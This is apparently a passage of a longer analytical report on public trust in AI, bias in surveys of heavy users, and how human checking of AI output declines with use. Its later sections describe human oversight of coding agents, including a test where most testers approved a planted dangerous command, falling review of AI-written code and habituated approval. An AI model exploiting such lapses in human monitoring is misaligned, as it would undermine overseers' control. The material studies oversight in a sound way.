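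In a British poll by Verian, 38% of adults were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of these, 68% used it at least occasionally, about the same as in the population as a whole, and 21% used it every day. We would expect worried people to use AI less than others if mistakes were driving many people away. Some may have become worried because of their own daily use, and others may have decided that the convenience was worth the risk.

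### What flat trust can rule out

The trend in public trust has two parts:

Change in public trust = (rise in use × effect of use on a user's trust) + change from everything else

Weekly use of AI rose by 17 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, while comfort with fully AI-made news stayed at 12%. The Reuters Institute disregards changes of up to 2 points, so comfort may have shifted by that much. If nothing else affected comfort, becoming a weekly user changed a person's chance of being comfortable by at most about 12 points in either direction (2 / 0.17). This is a loose limit, since a 12-point rise would double the current 12%.

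Polls over a longer period would set a tighter limit on how much using chatbots could raise trust. Weekly use rose by 33 points between 2024 and 2026. If using chatbots caused the whole 27-point gap between users and non-users in trust of chatbot news, that rise should have lifted the public's trust by about 9 points. A poll that asked the same question in both years would detect a change that large. So if trust in chatbot news stayed flat, using chatbots would be unlikely to explain the whole gap.

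Even this assumes that nothing else affecting trust has changed, and other things have. Suppose using AI raises the share who trust it by 9 points among new users, who make up 33% of the public, while bad news lowers it by 3 points among everyone. Use then adds 0.33 × 9, or about 3 points, to the public average, bad news takes 3 away, and the trend is flat, just as it would be if neither had any effect. Users and non-users in the Danish panel lost optimism equally, which is therefore better evidence against a large effect of use than any national trend.

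The rise in weekly use also overstates how many people were new to AI. By 2025, 61% of people in the six countries had used it at least once, so many who became weekly users in the following year had already tried it a few times. If early experiences change trust most, as Ma and colleagues' model implies, the largest changes in their trust may have happened before they became weekly users.

Changes in trust across the whole public don't show how trust changed among people who use AI. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 20% of UK adults said their trust in AI had risen over the past year, 24% said it had fallen and half said it had stayed the same. In the same survey, 59% had used AI frequently or occasionally and 37% had not used it at all. If everyone whose trust rose was a user, about a third of users gained trust (20 / 59), and the losses could all have come from people who had never tried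 AI. If everyone whose trust fell was a user, about four in ten users lost trust. The truth is surely somewhere in between. Separate figures for users and non-users would have narrowed the range considerably, although people's memories of what they thought a year ago are unreliable.

Pollsters could learn more at little cost by asking everyone in these surveys, including people who have stopped using AI, when they first used it. They could then follow, say, everyone who started in 2024 through each later survey, even with different respondents each time. If trust held steady within each starting year while it fell among users overall, the fall would come from newcomers. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, which reached its fourth wave in the winter of 2025–26, already includes an index of people's exposure to AI. Comparing people with equal exposure across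 waves would be a start, but starting dates would work better because they don't change between waves as exposure does.

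## How should attitude data from heavy users be read?

Heavy users, people who use AI daily or for many tasks, supply much of the data on attitudes to AI because they are the easiest to survey. Companies can invite them through their accounts, and they are interested enough in AI to answer questions about it. They know a lot about how well the tools work, but their answers are a poor measure of what the public thinks.

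### How users come to be over-represented

The most selective source is the rating button beneath a chatbot's answer. Only people using the product can press it, so the ratings leave out anyone who has already stopped using it.

Some studies admit only users. *Digital Companionship* (2025) included only people who had spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika, a companion chatbot, for at least a month. This requirement suits a study of how people use chatbots for company, but it excludes anyone who tried one and disliked it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recruited mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity tools, and 79.5% of the respondents used AI chat daily.

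Online panels, whose members answer surveys for money, can overrepresent heavy users even when they look more like the public. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) recruited 200 people through the panel company Prolific. Half used a chatbot daily, and another 29% did so a few times a week. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of six countries, 28% used generative AI daily. The Prolific study's researchers sensibly decline to estimate public opinion from their sample.

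Suppose 60% of daily users trust AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. If daily users make up 28% of the public, 38% of the public trust AI (0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 30). In a panel where half the members are daily users, the figure would be 45%. Weighting the answers by age, gender and education would remove only part of the error, because daily users would still be overrepresented within those groups.

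Sceptics may also decline to take part. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that involved AI as well as humans. Those who said they probably would averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, compared with 3.13 for those who probably wouldn't. Any study that uses an AI interviewer is likely to lose sceptics in the same way.

### Eighty thousand interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about AI. A version of Claude asked set questions and followed up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) analyses 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries. Claude rated each interview's sentiment from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted a 5 or above as positive. Anthropic reports that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively."

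Those people were Claude users, and only some Claude users could take part. Anthropic explains on its privacy site that the interviewer ran on its Free, Pro and Max plans but not on Claude for Work. People who used Claude only through an employer's account therefore could not take part, which would have left out many who use AI because their job requires it. The interview also took place inside Claude.ai, so people who had stopped opening the app were unlikely to complete it.

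Anthropic also removed about 29% of the responses it collected, based on the starting total of 112,846 given in *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Anthropic says it filtered out people who didn't answer the question about concerns, which came after the questions about hopes. Some of them may have quit in irritation, and others may have had nothing to complain about, so it isn't clear which way removing them shifted the results.

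Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes first may have led them to dwell on the positive. The Decoder's *Claude survey*, an article on a later analysis of the same interviews, warns that the sample "has a significant bias". But people can easily quote the 67% without those warnings, which makes it sound like a finding about the world's population.

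The large number of interviews does not fix this. With 80,508 people, chance alone would move the 67% by only about 0.3 points either way. Yet Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which covers a different group of about 2,000 Claude users, found that 80% were positive about AI, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Claude did the scoring both times. Differences in who took part or in how Claude scored the interviews are likelier explanations for the gap than a 13-point rise in Claude users' opinion of AI between December and March.

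The wellbeing study improves on the interviews because Anthropic went back to the same people and matched their answers to records of how they used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, so the follow-up covers only 28% of the original group. Huxiu reports that the follow-up group's average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only significant decline among the four measures of wellbeing. If the 1,568 missing people had lost an average of 0.30 points, the average fall across all 2,192 would be 0.24. If they had gained an average of 0.05, there would have been no fall.

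### What would happen if everyone used AI?

Take the Reuters Institute's figures for trust in news from chatbots, 44% among users and 17% among non-users. Counting as users the 10% of people who get news from chatbots weekly, the average is

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%

which matches the 20% that the Reuters Institute reports for people overall. A survey of users alone would more than double it.

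The Reuters Institute describes the 44% as applying to AI chatbot users in general, but the overall figure would be 20% only if users were about 11% of people (3 / 27). That is close to the share who get news from chatbots and far below the share who use chatbots for any purpose. So the 44% probably describes people who ask chatbots for news, and they tend to be more interested in news than other people. Among people extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who aren't very interested.

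If everyone started getting news from chatbots, the change in trust would depend on how much of the 27-point gap is caused by use. If selection explains the whole gap, the newcomers would keep their present views and trust would stay near 20%. If use causes the whole gap, the newcomers would become as trusting as today's users and trust would reach 44%. If use causes part of it, trust would be 19.7 + 0.9 × 27 × the share of the gap that use causes.

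| Share of the gap that use causes | Trust if everyone used chatbots for news |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A quarter | 26% |
| Half | 32% |
| All | 44% |

We can't tell from the survey which row is right, because the 44%, the 17% and the 20% would be the same today in all four cases. The rows also depend on newcomers reacting to chatbots as current users did. People who have avoided chatbots until now may be harder to impress, and if the first answers they got were bad enough, trust could end up below 20%. In the Danish panel, the gap between users and non-users already existed before ChatGPT's launch, which points towards the top rows, though the panel's question was about AI in health care.

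*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey YouGov conducted for Anthropic in late 2025 of 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. About 6% were "integrated users", who used AI at least once a day each for work and for personal purposes. They worried less than the public about every harm the survey listed and trusted every institution more, including AI companies. Anthropic calls them a preview of more intensive adoption, and possibly of where mainstream opinion is heading, an interpretation that AI companies have an obvious interest in.

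Nearly two thirds of integrated users, though, describe themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic says their lower worry probably reflects this outlook. If so, that is a reason to doubt the forecast, because most people who start using AI later will not be early adopters and may never share the outlook.

The forecast is safer where integrated users and the general public already agree. Among integrated users, 74% want the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. The gap is small, so it matters much less whether selection or use caused it. But selection and use could still have opposite effects that offset each other. Early adopters may have started out less supportive of government involvement than most people, and become more supportive once they used AI every day.

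### What heavy users know best

Heavy users, unlike non-users, can report where a tool fails in practice. In the 81,000 interviews, 37% of people brought up AI's unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, yet lawyers were also the group most likely to say AI had helped them make a decision. A survey that asked lawyers only for a trust score would record neither experience.

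Anthropic (2025) had earlier tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking sites, including 125 scientists. In 79% of the scientists' interviews, trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI for more of their research. One mathematician said that checking the output took about as much time as AI had saved. A company that wants to improve its product can learn more from a complaint like this than from a poll of people who have never tried it.

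PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations from February 2026, people who had used Claude for six months or longer succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same type of task and with the same model. They may have learned from experience what to ask for, or the people for whom Claude kept failing may have left before six months.

Heavy users' reports are less reliable about errors they haven't noticed and about their own habits. Of the professionals in Anthropic's test, 65% said that AI mainly worked alongside them and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In records of Claude conversations, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49% of tasks. The records came from different people, so the gap doesn't prove that the professionals misjudged themselves, but it is a reason to check self-reported use against logs.

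Heavy users can also worry about AI. In the same test, 86% of the general workforce sample said that AI saved them time, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that, among people whose work AI had sped up, those with the biggest gains were the most likely to say that it was replacing them or soon would. People whom AI had slowed down, many of them artists and writers, were also worried.

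In the YouGov survey, 54% of people who use AI daily at work worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. The lower figure for users seems to contradict the interviews, but the interviews compared users only with one another. People who expect AI to take their job may avoid it, which would make users as a group less worried. Among users, those who have watched it finish a day's work in an hour have more reason to worry about their own job.

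*Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a policy research organisation in Washington, reports a similar pattern in Pew data on about 5,100 employed Americans. Heavy users were people who said they used AI several times a day or almost constantly. Among respondents who thought AI would have a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49% of lighter users with similar jobs and backgrounds. Ford interprets expecting a major impact as concern, and concludes that experience with AI makes people see the risk as personal.

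The evidence for that is thin. Pew asked about a "major" impact, which could be a welcome one. The survey also ran in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when 35% of the workers already counted as heavy users. Most of them must have been thinking of other kinds of AI, such as voice assistants or shopping recommendations. Ford accepts that people who already saw AI reaching their own work might use it more for that reason. The bulletin has no funding statement.

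Comparing only users can also make two unrelated traits look related, an error statisticians call *collider bias*. Suppose that half of 100 people trust AI and half have a job that calls for it, with no link between the two. Then 25 people have both reasons to sign up, 25 only trust it, 25 only need it for work, and 25 have neither reason and stay away. Among the 75 who sign up, everyone who doesn't need AI for work trusts it, but only half of those who do need it (25 of 50) trust it. A company that surveyed these users would wrongly conclude that using AI for work damages trust.

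### Where their evidence is weak

Whether the public consents to AI and what limits it wants are questions that concern everyone AI affects. A bank may use AI to assess a loan application from a man who has never opened a chatbot. His view on whether the bank should be allowed to do that counts as much as a programmer's, but a survey of users would leave him out.

Users are also people who knew something of the risks and decided that AI was worth it. In the YouGov survey, integrated users were much less likely than the public to say that companies should slow or stop developing AI. Only 15% of all Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. An AI company that surveyed only its heaviest users would get a higher figure, and a government that relied on it would overestimate how much freedom the public wants companies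 to have.

Heavy use can change what people want from regulators, as the half-hour ChatGPT experiment in Britain suggested. Heavy users' opinions on limits are still worth having, but a regulator needs to know that they come from heavy users.

### Better surveys

A regulator commissioning a survey should ask about use before trust, because someone who has just told an interviewer that they distrust AI may play down how often they use it. The survey should ask how often respondents themselves use AI, what for, since when, and whether they have stopped. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey from June 2025 that asked about household use instead. In that survey, 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and only 13.8% of those adults trusted the information it gave. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey,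 three quarters of people who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. The countries and the wording differ, but the Census Bureau's figure also counts people who didn't use AI themselves, such as parents whose teenager did.

The sample should include people who have never used AI, and interviewers may have to look for them. In the small study *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), 14 of the 23 interviewees had never used a chatbot. Online panels are a poor choice for larger surveys, since even the YouGov sample covers only people with internet access. If a regulator has to use one, it can weight the panel to match the share of daily users found in a random-sample survey.

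A survey should publish trust separately for people who have never used AI, people who have stopped, occasional users and daily users, along with the size of each group and the cut-offs between them. Readers can then calculate the national average and also see how trust differs between groups, which the average alone doesn't show.

Companies can do some of this more easily, because they know who their users are and when they last logged in. A company could draw 1,000 people at random from each of three lists (daily users, occasional users, and people who cancelled or went quiet in the past six months) instead of inviting everyone and analysing whoever responds. It could pay them all the same amount, follow up with those who don't reply, and report each group's response rate. The date each person joined matters too, because the mix of customers changes. Anthropic (2026) notes in its March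 Economic Index that a rise in sign-ups from about February brought more casual users, and that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations in three months. An influx like that can change average trust even if no individual's trust changes.

To learn whether use changes trust, a company can follow new customers from their first week, including those who leave. A better method is to choose at random who gets a new feature first.

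Researchers can also run experiments in which existing users stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks were slightly less lonely (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16). Adding a few questions about trust before, during and after the break would show whether heavy users' trust in AI depends on daily use.

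Outside researchers can do some of the analysis. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and analysed data that Anthropic collected for them. Outside groups could study trust in the same way. They could also ask about customers who left, a subject that companies may prefer not to publicise.

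Finally, regulators and companies should compare trust with measured accuracy. Suppose pharmacists check a chatbot's answers to several hundred questions about medicines and find that 90% are right for common drugs and 60% for rare combinations. The regulator then asks people how many answers out of 100 they would expect to be right for each kind of question. Heavy users say 90 for both, and non-users say 50 for both. Heavy users are right about common drugs but 30 points too trusting on rare combinations, while non-users are 40 points too wary on common drugs and 10 points too wary on rare combinations. A general campaign to raise trust would help non-users with common drugs but put them at risk on rare combinations. A warning shown only on questions about rare combinations would help heavy users, who are the most likely to ask them.

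## Do people check AI less as they use it more?

How people use an AI's answers matters more for safety than how much they tell pollsters they trust it. In logs and field studies, some programmers and doctors become less vigilant as they work with AI. Others keep checking but choose when to do it, and trust is only part of the reason.

Researchers call this pattern *automation complacency*, which means watching a system less closely because it usually works. A complacent person may see no bad consequences for months if the system happens to make no serious mistakes.

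### When skipping the check makes sense

Suppose a paralegal uses AI to summarise contracts. Checking a summary takes her 3 minutes and catches 90% of errors. Each error that gets through costs her an hour. Checking is worth the time when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a check

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 minutes on average, so she checks every summary. With a better model that is right 99% of the time, a check saves only 0.54 minutes, so she checks one summary in ten to make sure the tool hasn't got worse.

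| Per 1,000 summaries | 90% reliable, all checked | 99% reliable, one in ten checked | 99% reliable, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hours spent checking | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Hours lost to errors | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The new model makes a tenth as many errors, but the paralegal misses almost as many as before. Her choice is still a good one, because she loses 14 hours in total, compared with 51 if she checked everything.

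Her choice looks worse if the errors affect someone else. If the client loses ten hours to each one, a check again saves an average of 5.4 minutes, even at 99% reliability, and the client would want every summary checked. She also needs to know how reliable the tool is. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile at about 94% reliability, so someone who thought a 90% reliable tool was right 95% of the time would stop checking too soon. People who miss errors overrate a tool in this way, as in the learning loop.

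### What users of coding agents approve

A coding agent is an AI that edits files and runs commands itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before each action unless the user turned the requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

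More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does after one instruction. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

These figures group people by experience, so they don't show whether individual users changed. All had signed up within the previous five months, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day, and few people use any tool that much. If people who turned off approvals from the start were about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share with approvals off would double without anyone changing their habits. A difference that large seems unlikely, so some users probably did change.

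The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful watching than it seems. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who have turned off approvals also get no requests to refuse, so they can only stop Claude before it finishes by interrupting.

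*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that programmers had agreed to make public. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and that rate held steady over time. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. The programmers were early adopters, and because the participants could differ from month to month, the trend can't show how any one person changed.

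Users in these logs pushed back on about 46% of turns, whether the agent had written all of the code or only some. Yet sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where the person and agent shared the writing. The tasks may have differed, but users may also have complained about visible problems, such as a program that doesn't run, while missing security flaws, which usually stay hidden until someone reads the code.

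People look less carefully at small requests than at big ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. A 97% approval rate could be right if nearly all the commands are harmless. To test whether people catch harmful ones, a research firm hired 1,053 testers for Anthropic and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

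Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been fast clickers. The testers were also working on a practice project, with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which gives it a reason to make human approval look unreliable. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for approval requests to be a dependable safeguard.

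The 39% rejection rate for plans supports the more favourable view, in which people check less often but at better moments. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, also supports it. One instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices reached a verifiable success in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level and above did so in 28% to 33%. So the people who delegated most per instruction did not get worse results.

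However, Claude rated each person's expertise from the conversation, partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who checked its work well were more likely to be rated as experts. The comparison is also between different people, and expertise here means knowledge of the subject, which someone can have without ever having used an agent.

### Who opens the source

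For people who use chatbots to find information, the nearest thing to a check is opening the source. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, not just chatbot users. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so the share among those users is about 44% (4 / 9). Because both figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

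People who click through from chatbots are also more likely than those coming from search or social media to want to verify the news or learn about its source. These are self-reports, which may make people look more careful than they are, and they come from a group unusually interested in news. A single survey also can't show whether people open fewer sources the longer they use chatbots.

### Doctors on days without AI

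The best-known evidence that AI makes professionals less vigilant comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

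The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations. Afterwards the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The same doctors worked in both periods, so a change of staff can't explain the drop. It remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, still lists differences in patients and season between the two periods, along with longer-term trends, as possible explanations.

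Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after they stopped using it, their adjusted rate was about the same as at the start. Six of the 13 doctors ended up finding fewer polyps than at the start, five found more and two hardly changed.

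Both results may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to searching with help rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

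Doctors may also learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI later performed better on their own than trainees taught without it. The study compared separate groups, with only six trainees in total.

None of this directly measures how well doctors check AI. But a doctor who searches less carefully without AI probably also searches less carefully with it, and so would be less likely to notice a growth the AI missed.

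### Ten minutes of help

Less practice can also make people worse at the task they are supposed to be checking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 Americans, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

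| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the second experiment's difference in skipping. That experiment gives the better estimate for fractions because it screened participants with a test they took without AI. The first experiment left out people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with an AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. The gap in problems solved was 16 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second.

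The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users in the second experiment who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

Liu and colleagues describe the results as an erosion of ability and persistence, but "erosion" may be too strong for the fractions results. People without AI solved about as large a share of the problems at the end as at the start, even though the final problems were harder, which suggests that they had learned something from their ten minutes of practice. People who asked for answers may have missed that learning rather than lost ability. The extra skipping in the reading experiment is harder to explain this way, though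 participants had little reason to persist when their pay didn't depend on it. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts or whether months of use would add to it.

Checking becomes less worthwhile when people lose a skill or never gain it. If the paralegal caught only half of the errors instead of 90%, checking the older, 90% reliable tool would save her 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average. The check itself takes 3 minutes, so she would have little reason to do it.

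### Trust, habit or time pressure

People might check less because they trust AI more, because approving has become a habit, or because they have too much to check. If trust is the reason, they would probably check AI's work less strictly than their colleagues'. If habit is the reason, they would probably approve things they would have refused had they stopped to look. If they have too much to check, they would probably check both AI's and their colleagues' work less.

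Time pressure has the clearest support as an explanation for less checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers a company that told its programmers to double their output. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed before they were added to the codebase fell from 89% to 68%. But AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments from human reviewers. If reviewers had been skipping AI's work because they trusted it, AI-written changes should have received fewer reviews and comments. The company was also bringing in AI reviewers, so some of the drop in human review may have been deliberate.

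Developers report something similar. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found it more demanding to monitor coding agents were more likely to say they had approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey asked each person once, so it compares different people rather than tracking change over time. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters who had adopted AI mainly for efficiency described embarrassing moments after someone sent an AI-written message without even glancing at it.

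Time pressure can't explain everything, because some reviewers have become less strict only with AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked the same 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the share they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The rise depended on each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better AI models probably aren't the whole explanation. Reviewers were right to approve more if they had learned that the code was good, but approval rates alone can't show whether they let more bugs through.

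That leaves trust and habit. Trust doesn't seem to explain all of it, since reviewers still say they are warier of AI's code than of people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had already passed automated tests. For changes that tidied up existing code, 146 were less willing to accept the AI's version than a person's without further explanation, and only 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and mentioned explanations more directly, so it probably exaggerates the difference. Still, someone who holds this view can approve the thirtieth AI change of the week out of habit. The testers who let dangerous commands through probably did so out of habit too, although a long run of harmless commands also gives people a reason to trust the next one.

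Better AI can make people try less, as it did with the paralegal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a higher-quality one. The researchers who ran the experiment called this "falling asleep at the wheel". They compared recruiters who worked with different AIs, so the experiment shows the effect of AI quality, not of long use.

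Some projects have become stricter about reviewing agents' code as they gained experience with agents. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' code changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for human changes. Projects that skipped reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, apparently because they judged bug fixes to be riskier. These figures describe projects, not individual reviewers, and the drop may come from new projects that had stricter rules from the start. The figures also count reviews without measuring their care, so they are compatible with the 400 reviewers giving each change less attention.

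A changing mix of projects can also exaggerate a decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review became rarer in open-source AI research projects as evidence of AI use grew. The decline was smaller when the analysis followed the same active projects throughout, though the median review rate still fell to 40%. Reviewers also left fewer comments per line on changes with no detectable AI involvement. Some of those changes probably contained undetected AI-written code, but a growing workload would also produce a general fall in comments.

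Time pressure probably explains most skipped reviews, and habit explains the careless approvals. Trust probably has more influence on which kinds of work people stop checking. To help employers find out which problem they have, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a useful test, which is to occasionally give reviewers a wrong but harmless proposal, blocked from taking effect, and record whether they notice. If reviewers catch these proposals on quiet days but miss them on busy ones, they need fewer approvals to handle. If they miss them on quiet days too, extra time won't help unless something also makes them check.

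## Does growing reliance weaken norms of oversight?

When a programmer stops reading AI-written code carefully, their habit has changed, but the team's norm changes only when colleagues stop expecting anyone to read it. A norm depends on what people think others do and what they think others would disapprove of. A programmer who skips a check and hopes nobody notices still has the old norm, while one who mentions it without embarrassment probably doesn't.

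The studies of code reviewers, doctors and coding agents recorded what people did. They show that some people check less, but they can't show whether anyone's standards have fallen.

### From one person's habit to a shared standard

Suppose ten colleagues check contracts that AI has drafted. One checks every draft regardless of what the others do. A second checks as long as at least one colleague does, a third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who checks only if all nine others do. At first everybody checks, but then one of them comes to rely on the AI and stops.

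- If the tenth person stops, nothing else happens, because the others still see enough colleagues checking.
- If the sixth stops, the four people who need more company than that drop out one after another, and five go on checking.
- If the first stops, everyone else eventually stops too.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used threshold models in 1978 to explain why crowds of similar people can behave very differently. In the case of AI oversight, who relies on AI matters more than how many people do. People also rarely see each other check. They see how fast approvals arrive, and if they mistake a quick check for no check, the norm of checking could break down even though most of the team is still careful.

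Reliance could lower a shared standard by at least four routes.

| Route | What would confirm it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI come to want fewer limits on it | The same people's support for specific limits falls after they start using AI, and stays lower for months | Shown right after use, untested beyond that |
| Skipped checks that cause no harm come to seem normal | Colleagues expect less checking after a run of harmless skips, though the AI is no more accurate | Plausible: some people check less, but what they expect of each other is unmeasured |
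| Organisations cut the staff and time that checking needs | Hours per check fall faster than the AI's error rate | Plausible, with some support from one company's records |
| Dependence makes stopping costly | An organisation finds a serious fault and keeps the system because it can't work without it | Untested for organisations, mixed for individual skills |

### Do users want fewer limits?

In the British experiment, support for government limits on AI was about 8 points lower among people who had just used ChatGPT. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to gain from AI while others lost out, which would explain why they also wanted more government help for workers. Using AI may therefore change the kind of government action people want, from restricting the technology to compensating those it harms. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Haslberger and colleagues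 cite, people who read about the risks of new technology became more supportive of slowing it down.

Public opinion has stayed wary as use has spread. In a poll of 2,140 US adults that the research centre AP-NORC ran in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% against 54%), but large majorities in both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use among US adults rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the wording of the question changed. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which draws on the same standing panel as the AP-NORC poll, found that daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025.

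This isn't strong evidence that use leaves support for oversight intact, because a poll of this size could miss the decline that the British experiment predicts. If becoming a user lowered a person's support for limits by 8.3 points, as in that experiment, a 16-point rise in use would lower national support by roughly 1.3 points (0.16 × 8.3). The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points.

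By the same figures, support for regulation would fall by only about 8 points even if everyone became a user, and 58% of the British participants who used ChatGPT still wanted limits. Use would have to keep lowering support month after month to turn the public against regulation, and nobody has tested whether it does.

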